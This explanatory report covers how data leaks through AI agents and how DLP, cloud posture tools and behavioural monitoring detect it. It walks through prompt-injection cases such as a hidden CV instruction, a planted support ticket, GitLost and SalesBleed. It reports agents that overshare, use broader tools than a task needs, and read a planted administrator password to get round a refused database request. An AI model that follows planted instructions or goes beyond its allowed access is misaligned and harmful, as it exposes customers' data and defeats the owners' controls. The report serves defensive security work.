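# Layered defence against data theft through AI systems: adding behavioural detection to existing cloud controls

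## How data leaves through an AI system

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation. Companies have long defended against it with software that inspects outgoing files and messages, limits who can access which records, and monitors network connections. They designed these controls for people and conventional programs. Organisations now also connect language models to their mailboxes, customer databases and document stores, and these models can move data too. AI-mediated exfiltration is exfiltration in which an AI system reads, transforms or sends the data. It includes unauthorised movement that nobody intended, such as when an assistant emails a salary list to the wrong supplier.

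### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

Most of the new risk comes from agents. An agent is software in which a language model decides, step by step, which tools to use. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research, describes a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome, and repeats until it finishes the task. Each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as querying a database or sending an email. The model only writes the request. Other software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists the common tools: web browsing, code execution, files and databases, outside services such as mail and payments, and messages to other agents.

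A chatbot with no tools can disclose a secret only in its answer, so filtering the answer is enough. Defenders have to look in more places with an agent because, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, sensitive data also passes through the queries it writes, the rows it gets back, the contents of its tool calls, the notes it keeps for later sessions and the messages it sends to other agents. Agents also often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

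Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is an indirect injection, because the candidate never had access to the system and only wrote something that it would later read. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system.

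Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers largely fixed by making the database engine treat user input strictly as data. David C argues that no such fix may exist for language models. A model receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one), with no built-in separation between instructions to follow and data to read. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone without those privileges can manipulate into using them. He advises limiting what a successful injection could do, knowing what normal operation looks like, and logging enough to notice departures from it.

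### Three causes

The cause that gets the most attention is an outsider planting instructions. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes a demonstration by the security firm Noma Labs against GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let an AI agent handle tasks in software projects. The researchers opened an issue, a kind of public request, in a public repository of an organisation that used the product. The agent read the issue, fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The researchers needed no credentials and wrote no code. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attacker needed only to send an email. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported on SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that could let prompt injection expose customer records held in Salesforce.

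Demonstrations like these show that an attack can work, but not how often. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured the success rate on a fictitious banking agent, using planted messages that asked it to email out personal data it had seen while working. The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average across 16 tasks and about 15% across a wider set of 48. Most models withheld passwords even when tricked, but gave away details such as balances and addresses. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, so the percentages are out of date. SalesBleed, from September 2026, is better evidence that the problem persists.

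An authorised user can take data without planting any text if the agent has wider permissions than the user, because the agent can do what the user could not do directly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from ASD's ACSC and five other agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches. An insider who is outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The same difference in permissions can let an agent release data. The guidance also mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Such cases are awkward to investigate because the audit log shows a trusted agent doing something it had permission to do.

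The remaining cause is an agent that leaks data with no attacker involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the machine instead, and leaked live passwords. Other agents leak data because they misjudge what to share. In a simulated software renewal negotiation described by LeadDev, an agent gave the vendor suitable facts about current usage, but also disclosed its own side's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and a planned acquisition. The task comes from CI-Work, a benchmark of 125 simulated office tasks by Wenjie Fu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology and colleagues. LeadDev reports that higher task completion rates often went with more privacy violations.

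Several groups have tried to measure this kind of leak. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) looks at the step before it, when an agent fetches data, and finds widespread unnecessary collection across 1,182 cases and ten agents. *ToolMinimize* (2026) examines what models then put into tool calls on 20 realistic tasks. With GPT-4o, 81.5% of calls contained at least one piece of personal data that the task did not need. An explicit privacy instruction cut that to 36%, but the same kind of instruction only reduced the rate for a Llama model from 81% to 76.2%. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports a finding by Cyberhaven, a company that sells data security, that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. These were publishing tasks, and the agents had permission to publish externally, so the figure should not be read as a rate for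 office work in general.

Agents may not need to overshare to be useful. In *SPILLage* (2026), a test of web agents on live shopping sites, removing irrelevant personal information before the run raised task success by up to 17.9%.

In one test, AI agents leaked sensitive data about as often without an attacker as with one. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios on five models and counted a leak whenever a sensitive field appeared that the task did not require. With no attacker, 26.6% of final answers contained a leak, and messages between agents did so in 69.3% of runs. With the strongest attacker, the figures were 26.8% and 66.3%. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the high rate for messages to its attack scenarios, but these figures contradict that explanation. An attacker can still do more harm than accidental leakage by choosing what to take and where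 to send it, which a count of leaked fields does not measure. But the similar rates suggest that a defence built only to detect injected instructions would miss much of the leakage.

### Four routes out

*How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud* (Ben Naim, 2026) distinguishes four routes by which data can leave through an AI system. Ben Naim is a vice president at ARMO, a security vendor that sells behavioural detection, and his article argues for that product. However, the academic surveys list much the same routes, so his list does not depend on that argument. He leaves out copying a model through repeated queries and recovering its training data, which require different detection methods.

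The simplest route is the agent's answer. A user asks a question, and the agent looks up data that the user should not have and includes it in the reply. The network traffic looks normal because the reply goes to a legitimate user. El Yagoubi and colleagues found unneeded sensitive data in 43.2% of final answers when one agent worked alone and in 27.2% when two agents shared the work.

Data can also leave in an external tool call, such as an email, chat message, support ticket or web request. The mail tool cannot distinguish a proper reply from a summarised database, since both are text in the body of a message. On a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. *Silent Egress* (2026), which recorded network traffic instead of reading answers, shows that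 the user may see no sign of the leak. Data can also leave through a channel that doesn't look like a message, as in SalesBleed, where it went out through DNS, the system software uses to look up internet addresses.

Data can also leave more slowly, through a store that others can read. The agent writes it to a wiki page, a search index or a shared folder, and someone with wider read access collects it later. GitLost used this route when the agent posted a comment on a public page. When the store is internal, the write never crosses the organisation's boundary, and the data may reach the wrong person hours or weeks later. An agent's long-term memory can be such a store, because a note from one user's session may resurface in another's.

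The last route is a hand-over to another agent. One agent delegates part of a job and includes more context than the job needs, and the second agent may be able to send data to places the first cannot reach. In a healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Across all their runs, 41.7% had a clean final answer but a leak in the internal messages or memory. Their benchmark counts oversharing within one organisation as a leak, although it is exposure and not yet exfiltration, on the principle that even trusted components should receive only what they need. If the second agent belongs to another company, the data leaves the organisation at the hand-over, and each company can observe only its own side.

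### What each control checks

Four kinds of control bear on these routes, and each starts from a different question.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks content for sensitive material, such as a string of digits structured like a card number, and logs, alters or blocks its transfer. Sensitive material is harder to recognise when an agent has turned the records into prose.

A cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) is a suite that checks cloud configuration, permissions, vulnerabilities and workloads. It can reveal that an agent has access to a database it does not need, but it reveals much less about how the agent uses that access. Ben Naim observes that the configuration is identical whether the agent reads three rows a day or 24,000 in a minute.

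Egress monitoring checks where network traffic goes when it leaves a workload or an organisation, often against an allowlist of the only destinations permitted. A company's own mail gateway is normally on that list, so an email sent through it passes this check whatever the email contains.

Behavioural detection compares what an agent does with a baseline, the recorded description of that agent's normal behaviour, and raises an alert when the two differ. It does not have to judge the content or the destination, which is why it is the only method in ARMO's own coverage table with visibility into all four routes. It does need detailed records, and an agent whose behaviour is regular enough to define a baseline.

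### The support-agent example

Ben Naim makes his case with an invented scenario, published in April 2026, in which a customer support agent has been running for three weeks. It reads a table of support tickets, writes to a table of responses, and sends about 40 emails a day of 200 to 800 bytes each. Its permissions allow much more than this, because developers tend to grant broad access so that nothing breaks. This type of agent is realistic enough. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* includes a refund agent with access to a database and a file system.

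One Tuesday the agent reads a ticket that contains a planted instruction. Two seconds later it queries the customer table, which it has never accessed before, and gets back 2,400 records. Instead of writing its usual response to the ticket, it uses the mail tool to send a 28-kilobyte summary to the attacker. The mail tool is permitted, the destination visible on the network is an approved gateway, and the message is too small to trigger the DLP software. The CNAPP raises only a low-severity alert about the connection. About forty minutes later a support manager notices the email.

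In this account, the behavioural layer detects three departures from the baseline: a new table, an unfamiliar order of actions, and an oversized email. Ben Naim puts the last at two orders of magnitude above the baseline. The 28-kilobyte email is 35 times the size of the agent's largest ordinary email, and close to the most that 40 ordinary emails could carry in a day. Spread over 2,400 records, it holds about 12 bytes per record, enough for a name and little more, so it contains a digest of the customer table rather than a full copy.

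ARMO sells the behavioural layer that catches this attack, and it invented the example, so it could choose how far the agent would stray from its baseline. A subtler leak might stay much closer to the baseline. Harmless runs can also stray from it, as Ben Naim acknowledges with the examples of a newly connected data source and a legitimate bulk report. Tighter permissions could also have helped. The agent had not used the customer table for three weeks, and if somebody had removed its access, the query would have failed and the agent would have had no data to email.

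Ben Naim describes the behavioural layer as an addition to the older tools, not a replacement for them. The six government agencies, ASD's ACSC and its partners, have no product to sell and similarly recommend several overlapping controls within an organisation's existing security framework. These include DLP tuned to the behaviour of agents and monitoring against behavioural baselines. Agreement on the principle leaves open how much each layer catches, how many false alarms it raises and what it costs to run. An organisation needs to know this before it can decide whether to keep its old controls as they are, replace them, or add behavioural detection to them.

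## Data loss prevention: recognising sensitive content

Ben Naim argues that DLP cannot detect AI-mediated exfiltration because it recognises sensitive data by its form, which an agent can change. This argument applies well to pattern rules, but DLP products can include several other detectors, some of which do not depend on the form of the text.

His coverage table is milder than his conclusion, since it rates DLP as partly effective on outgoing tool calls and blind only on the other three routes. DLP misses sensitive content in an agent's answer because the agent has rewritten it. It misses hand-overs between agents because DLP tools do not usually monitor traffic between a company's internal services. Moving the check there would solve the second problem without a better detector.

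### Five kinds of detector

A pattern rule describes the format of a sensitive value and returns the position of each string that matches. It needs no company data beforehand. Many rules add a checksum, a calculation that most random or mistyped numbers fail. Card numbers use the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the unchanged digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10.

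One example is 5555 5555 5555 4444, a card number that payment companies publish for testing. The digits to double are six fives and two fours. Each five becomes 10, whose digits add up to 1, and each four becomes 8, which makes 6 + 16 = 22. The other eight digits, also six fives and two fours, add up to 38. The total is 60, so the number passes. One random number in ten also passes, so a file of 10,000 random sixteen-digit order numbers would contain about 1,000 apparent card numbers. Rules can reduce these false alarms by also requiring a genuine issuer prefix or a nearby word such as "expiry". American Social Security numbers have no check digit, so a rule for them is weaker still.

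Exact matching starts from the company's own records. An administrator exports the columns to protect, puts the values in a standard form (lower case, no spaces or hyphens) and stores a hash of each in an index. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a value but hard to reverse. The software standardises and hashes the words and numbers in each outgoing message, looks for those hashes in the index and reports which row matched. A sensible rule requires matches on two or more fields from one row, because a common first name alone would match a lot of ordinary mail. Exact matching raises fewer false alarms than pattern matching, but somebody has to keep the index current, and it misses values that the agent rounds or describes in words, because their hashes no longer match.

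Document fingerprints extend the idea to text without fixed fields, such as contracts or source code. The software cuts a document into overlapping fragments, say words 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, and stores their hashes. It needs a copy of every document it protects, and it reports the share of fragments that a message has in common with each document. With three-word fragments, changing one word alters at most three of them, so a copied paragraph still matches after light editing, but a thorough paraphrase alters nearly all of them.

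A trained classifier needs examples instead of records. To detect medical information, for instance, people collect texts with and without it and train a model to tell them apart. The classifier returns a category and a score, and an administrator sets the minimum score for an alert. The classifier can flag a sentence that appears in no company file, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

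Sensitivity labels let DLP software recognise sensitive files without analysing their content. A person or an automatic rule marks a file "Confidential", and the software reads the mark. This works only if the file was labelled correctly and the label stays with the data. If an agent uses data from a labelled spreadsheet to write a sentence in an email, the label does not carry over unless the agent's platform tracks where the sentence came from.

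### One record in three forms

Suppose a lender's customer table contains this fictional row:

> Dana Whitlock, dana.whitlock@example.com, 5555555555554444, 4210.55, missed three payments since redundancy

An agent might rearrange it:

> Card: 5555-5555-5555-4444. Name: Whitlock, Dana. Owed: 4,210.55. Email: dana.whitlock@example.com. Note: missed three payments since redundancy.

Or it might write a summary:

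> Since losing her job, Dana Whitlock has fallen three payments behind and owes a little over four thousand pounds.

In this example, the exact-match index holds names, email addresses and card numbers, the classifier is trained to recognise personal finances, and the table has a "Confidential" label. If each address or number counts as one word, the row has ten words and therefore eight overlapping three-word fragments.

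| Detector | Raw row | Reformatted row | Prose summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card pattern with Luhn check | Fires | Fires if the rule allows hyphens | Does not fire |
| Exact matching, two fields required | Fires | Fires | Does not fire: only the name matches |
| Fingerprint, three-word fragments | Fires: 8 of 8 match | 3 of 8 match, so it depends on the threshold | Does not fire: none match |
| Trained classifier | Should fire | Should fire | May fire |
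| "Confidential" label | Fires if the platform carries the label over | The same | The same |

These entries are inferred from how the detectors work, and a real product's settings could change them. They support Ben Naim's point about pattern rules and show that exact matching and fingerprints can also fail on prose. The classifier and the label might still catch the summary. The card rule protected little even before the data was summarised. The raw row contained Dana Whitlock's debts and redundancy, but the rule fired only because a card number was next to them.

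Ben Naim's support agent example supports his argument less well than it first appears to. The agent's email had room for little more than each customer's name. If it listed the names, a rule that requires two fields per customer could miss it, but a rule that counts the different customers named in a message would fire, because an ordinary support reply names only one. If the email contained only totals and averages, neither rule would catch it.

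Checking the data before it reaches the model avoids much of the difficulty. A check between the database and the model works on the raw record, which is easier to recognise than a summary the model might write later. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whole files. They hide identifiers in realistic decoy documents so that a check can recognise these documents before an AI service takes them in.

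An early check cannot block every sensitive record, though, because a support agent has to read customer records to do its job. The check can mask the card number or limit how many rows come back. A company still needs to check what goes out, because the early check cannot establish whether the agent will later send the remaining details to the right person.

### Comparing a message with what the agent has read

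Software that checks an outgoing message can also use the agent's log, which records what the agent read beforehand. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which compares the two after a run has finished. An administrator lists some tools as sources, such as web search, incoming email and stored memory, and others as sinks, such as sending email or posting to a web address. For each use of a sink, NeuroTaint tests whether content from a source reached it. It applies four tests in order, from exact tests that need little computation to broad tests that need a lot.

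1. **Verbatim marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the text that a source returns. If the code turns up in an outgoing message, the text almost certainly came from that source. A freshly written summary will often leave the code out, and NeuroTaint cannot always add one, for example to a live web page.

2. **Shared wording.** NeuroTaint finds the longest series of matching text that occurs in the same order in both places, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match. Counted in words, the summary of Dana Whitlock's record shares "Dana", "Whitlock", "three" and "payments" with the ten-word row. That gives 4/10 = 0.4, so this test flags a summary that the pattern, exact-match and fingerprint detectors missed.

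3. **Similar meaning.** A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. NeuroTaint computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for content that the agent retrieved from memory or a document store.

4. **Similar fragments.** A long page that contains one leaked paragraph may not resemble the outgoing message as a whole. NeuroTaint therefore splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the message. The same problem arises when an agent reads thousands of records and leaks one.

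If all four tests find nothing, another language model judges whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the source had contained neutral text. This step is meant to catch instructions that redirect an agent even though none of their wording appears in the message.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a source reached or influenced a sink. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 (93.5%) and raised false alarms on 16 of the other 200 (8%). It caught all 60 cases that needed only the marker or shared wording, and all 15 that needed fragment matching. It missed 10 of the 85 that depended on similar meaning, mostly where the agent had paraphrased the text several times. It also missed three of the 40 cases of influence without shared content.

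The 8% false-alarm rate needs more caution than the detection rate. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the message and the source covered the same topic but no content had passed between them. It flagged only two of the other 186 harmless scenarios, about 1%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many same-topic scenarios the benchmark contains. In an office, an agent that reads about a contract and then writes about contracts is doing ordinary work, so the rate there could be much higher than 8%.

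For comparison, Cai and colleagues ran FIDES, a system that labels sources and sinks and treats a path between them as strong evidence of a leak. It raised false alarms on 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios and missed 92 of the 200 real flows. Sensitivity labels can cause false alarms too. If everything an agent writes after reading a confidential table inherits the label, the platform will stop many harmless messages. The benchmark favours NeuroTaint, since Cai and colleagues built it around the kinds of flow their tool tracks. NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same on two older benchmarks that count unsafe actions instead.

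A second review can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows, which reduced the detection rate to 89.5%. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the instructions listed topical overlap as a reason to dismiss an alert and directed the model to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data.

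The main results also come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker model. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the measured detection rate fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models block some attacks before anything reaches a sink, so the lower rate does not by itself mean that the comparison works less well.

A company would have to adapt this method for DLP. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted text, such as a web page with a planted instruction, whereas DLP has to track confidential data. An administrator could list the customer table as a source, but the published error rates might not apply to that use. The tool also runs after the event, so its alert would arrive after the email had been sent. A match also shows only that data moved, not whether the movement was authorised. An email to Dana Whitlock about her own arrears would match her record as closely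 as the same email to a stranger, so the rule also has to check the recipient.

### What happens to data at the model provider

Many companies rent their models from outside providers. When an agent reads a customer record, its next request to the model carries that record to the provider, even if the agent never sends an email. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what can happen to such requests by planting canary tokens in them, which are fake secrets that reveal when somebody uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the test uncovered breaches at three providers, prompt theft, and disregard for customers' privacy settings.

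*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and working access keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, so Dragos could trace any use of a key or link to one prompt. In the largest breach, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about two hundred keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three hacked providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

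The customers' privacy settings did not prevent this. Some of the stolen requests asked for zero data retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. That setting does not stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. There may have been more than three breaches, because the test would not have detected a thief who copied the prompts without using the keys or links.

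Prompts have also been exposed without a break-in. According to a Chinese-language news summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), resellers on one marketplace could log and keep the prompts they handled. Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its model. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, acknowledged that its security monitoring had recorded links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. It switched the mechanism off on the affected routes and reported no sign that other prompt content had reached third parties.

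Many of the requests passed through intermediaries. OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three of these providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the entry points for particular models), some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

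### PayPal's gateway

A company can reduce this exposure by removing sensitive values from requests before they leave the company. PayPal does this at an LLM gateway, a proxy that handles requests to language models so that policy and logging apply in one place. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, who built and run the system, describe it in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026).

The gateway's DLP stage combines pattern rules with a detection model that PayPal trained and hosts. The model uses the surrounding text, which often determines whether a date or number is sensitive. Both detectors check the request before it reaches an outside provider. When an agent has just read a customer row, they provide the early check described above, because the row is still in its raw form.

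Each use case has a policy that determines whether the gateway blocks a request containing sensitive values, redacts the values by masking or removing them, or pseudonymises them. Pseudonymising replaces each value with a realistic substitute in the same format, and the gateway restores the original in the answer. Redaction can prevent a model from completing its task, because it cannot apply an age limit to a masked birth date. A substitute date keeps the sentence readable but could still produce the wrong age. If the gateway pseudonymised Dana Whitlock's record, the provider would receive a false name and card number, and someone who stole the record from the provider would learn that somebody owed £4,210.55 but not who.

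Sasidharan and colleagues designed the gateway's DLP check to fail closed, which means that the gateway does not send a request if it cannot complete the check. Access control also fails closed. The service that collects performance metrics fails open, so its failure does not interrupt traffic. If a policy update fails, the gateway keeps the last working version. The drawback of failing closed is that applications that require the DLP check stop working when the check does.

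Mistaken rules can also interrupt work. PayPal introduces new spending limits in shadow mode, in which the gateway records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. Administrators can then study the rule's effect on real traffic before they enforce it. The paper describes shadow mode for spending limits and pilot programmes, not for DLP, but it would seem to suit a DLP rule with an unknown false-positive rate.

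As of September 2026 the gateway handled about 200 billion tokens a day and served more than 12,000 developers. These figures cover all its traffic, but only use cases with sufficiently sensitive data go through DLP. In a benchmark against a simulated model, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, the level that only one request in a hundred exceeds. The benchmark covered identifying the caller, finding the model, obtaining credentials and rewriting the request, and does not list DLP among these steps. It also left out all processing of the response, where pseudonymisation has to restore the original values. The benchmark therefore measures the delay from the basic gateway, and the delay that DLP adds is unknown.

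The gateway also covers only part of an agent's work. It controls which models an application may use, while a separate PayPal system controls access to tools. Inspecting a prompt therefore does not check the email that an agent sends afterwards. PayPal is working on extending the gateway to tool calls.

Sasidharan and colleagues publish no detection rate or false-positive rate for the DLP stage. They report that its accuracy varies with the type of data and that it "reduces rather than eliminates exposure". PayPal uses DLP alongside the classification of each use case and its contracts with model providers.

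## Cloud posture tools: limiting what an agent can reach

DLP checks data that an agent already holds. A CNAPP can reduce how much the agent can obtain, mostly by finding excess permissions and other weaknesses that somebody can fix before an attack. A CNAPP bundles several tools that examine different things. Ben Naim argues that CNAPPs validate configuration and miss behaviour, which fairly describes their oldest part but not the whole bundle.

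### Five tools in one suite

Configuration checks read settings through the cloud provider's APIs, compare each setting with a rule, and report the resources that break it. The rules for AI services in Microsoft's *AI security posture management* include connecting through a private address and using platform-managed identities. Wiz, a cloud security company that is now part of Google Cloud, also checks whether customers have switched on the model provider's filters for prompts and answers. Microsoft says its suite typically checks for new data every hour.

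Entitlement analysis compares what an identity is allowed to do with what it has done. An agent usually acts under a service account or role, so the comparison works for agents as well as for other software. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes an analyser that compares each role's permissions with CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a cloud account. The analyser repeats the comparison every 24 hours and reports permissions that the role has not used for 90 days. It can also draft a policy that keeps only the permissions in use.

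Sensitive-data discovery scans stored files and databases to identify what kind of data each one holds. Without this information, an alert about access to a customer table looks no more urgent than one about access to test data. Datadog's *Agentless Scanning* describes a scanner that examines cloud storage every 12 hours by default. The June 2026 entries in Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* include discovery inside PostgreSQL and MySQL databases on Amazon's cloud.

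Vulnerability scanning often works on a copy. Microsoft analyses a snapshot of a virtual machine's disks, so the scan doesn't affect the machine itself. It reports installed software, known flaws, malware, and secrets such as passwords left in files. According to Microsoft's *Enable agentless machine scanning*, the scan runs once every 24 hours and skips machines that are switched off. Prisma Cloud's *Agentless Scanning* also gives 24 hours as the default interval. Both tools would miss a machine that starts, runs an AI agent and stops between two scans.

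Workload protection uses a sensor on the host that reports activity in real time, such as programs starting and network connections opening. Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz* describes one that runs in the operating system's kernel and supports both detection and protection. This part of the suite monitors behaviour, but at the level of programs, not agents. An agent's database query and email may both come from one ordinary process.

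### A path from a support ticket to the customer table

These tools produce a great many findings, most of them minor on their own. Suites therefore combine the findings in a graph. Its nodes are machines, identities, agents and data stores, and its links show which of these can connect to, act as or read another. Microsoft searches its graph for attack paths, which are sequences of steps from an entry point outside the organisation to a valuable target, such as a database of sensitive records. It also probes entry points from outside to confirm that an attacker could reach them. Microsoft's *New era of agents new era of posture* (2026) describes a path from an API exposed to the internet, through an agent, to the storage container that supplies the agent with sensitive data.

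For Ben Naim's support agent, the path might run like this:

1. Anyone can submit a ticket through a public web form.
2. The form saves the ticket in a table that the agent reads.
3. The agent's database account may also read the customer table.
4. The customer table contains personal data.
5. The agent's mail tool can write to any address.

Entitlement analysis could find the third step, and data discovery the fourth. The second is harder to find because the attacker never connects to the agent. A graph built only from network connections and permissions could show the agent as safely internal, since it only reads from a company table. Some suites try to fill this gap by examining the agent's tools. Microsoft flags agents whose combination of tools exposes them to indirect prompt injection, and recommends human approval when such an agent also has a lot of autonomy. Wiz sorts an agent's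 tools by what they can do, such as read data, execute code or modify infrastructure.

Removing any one step breaks the path. The agent needs the first two to do its job, and the company could narrow the fifth by allowing replies only to the customer who opened the ticket. The third is the easiest to remove because the agent has never used that permission.

### Working out what to remove

Unused permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. The number of records an identity can reach is a better measure of exposure to theft than the number of permissions it holds, because hundreds of permissions may lead to nothing sensitive while a single one opens the customer database.

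Ben Naim does not give the size of the tables, and the 2,400 records in his scenario cover only enterprise customers. The figures below are invented.

| Table | Records | Agent may read | Agent has read | Read access to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 9,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket responses | 8,500 | Yes | No, only written | No |
| Customers | 12,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Invoices | 50,000 | Yes | No | No |
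| Staff | 500 | Yes | No | No |

An administrator can fill in the third column from the database's permissions and the fourth from its query log. The change cut the number of records that someone who hijacked the agent could reach from 80,000 to 9,000, a drop of 89%, and the agent could still do everything it had done so far. The other 71,000 records are out of its reach even if no tool detects the injection.

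The change also helps when there is no attacker, because an agent cannot fall back on permissions it does not have. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes used broader tools than a task needed, and did so more often after a tool had failed. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 were among the better models, with rates under 10%.

A CNAPP may not be able to produce this table by itself. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes unused permissions by service and action, not by database table. If all five tables are in one database that the agent uses every day, the cloud-level comparison could show no unused permissions. The administrator would then need the database's own permissions and logs.

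An agent may also need permissions it has not used yet. The agent has been running for three weeks and may need the invoice table at the end of the quarter. A 90-day window would include that use but could miss an annual task, so the agent's owner should review the list of unused permissions, and someone should be able to restore access quickly.

AWS automatically closes a finding about an unused permission once the permission is used, so if a hijacked agent used one, the warning about it would disappear at the next evaluation. These findings help a company only if it acts on them before an attack, and investigators should check recently closed ones.

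The remaining 9,000 tickets are still sensitive because customers put names, addresses and complaints in them. Reducing that number requires controlling more than tables. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege, which means granting only the access a job needs, at five levels: the tools an agent can choose from, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned, and the authority passed to a sub-agent. The company could replace the support agent's free choice of queries with a tool that returns only the ticket the agent is handling. If the ticketing software, not the model, sets the ticket number, a hijacked run can reach one ticket instead of 9,000. A developer has to build that restriction into the application.

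### What tighter permissions leave open

An attacker can use any access the agent keeps. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured this for deletion in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They gave small open-weight models hazardous tasks on nine database and data-streaming systems. On eight of them, they compared the default set-up with a least-privilege one, usually built from the vendor's documentation. The restrictions eliminated the loss of original records on two systems, Valkey and Kafka, but made almost no difference on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, between a third and a little over half of the loss came from deletions that a planted instruction requested and the restricted account still allowed.

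Kaya and colleagues added the analysis behind these results after seeing their first tables. It covered deletion by weak models, so the percentages are a poor guide to theft by current ones. The mechanism should also apply to reading, because a database that permits a query does not check the query's purpose.

The same experiment showed that counting only an agent's own permissions can understate what it can reach. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in an application table. In 24 of 4,032 trials under restricted permissions, an agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, did this in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. If the support tickets in the example contained a working database password, the agent could again reach all 80,000 records. The secret scanning in a CNAPP is therefore directly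 relevant to the calculation, provided it covers database tables as well as disks.

Permissions on tools have a similar limit. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a banking agent that reads a landlord's notice and updates the standing order for the rent. The notice also contains a planted instruction to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker. A rule that allows or blocks tools by name must either allow both calls or block both.

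Sharma and colleagues measured how much unneeded authority five agent defences left open. They offered each defence calls that the task did not require, and weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or a third party. The score is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allowed, divided by the total weight of all those offered. For example, a defence that blocks an unneeded read (weight 1) but allows an email to a stranger (weight 27) stops half the unneeded calls, yet its score is 27/28, or 96% left open. Two of the defences had nearly identical scores, but the tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Tight permissions therefore need not make an agent less useful, although none of the five defences was a CNAPP.

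Permissions also do not limit volume, since the same permission covers three tickets or all 9,000. More frequent scans would not help, because even a scan during a theft would show the same configuration as the day before.

### Runtime detection inside the suites

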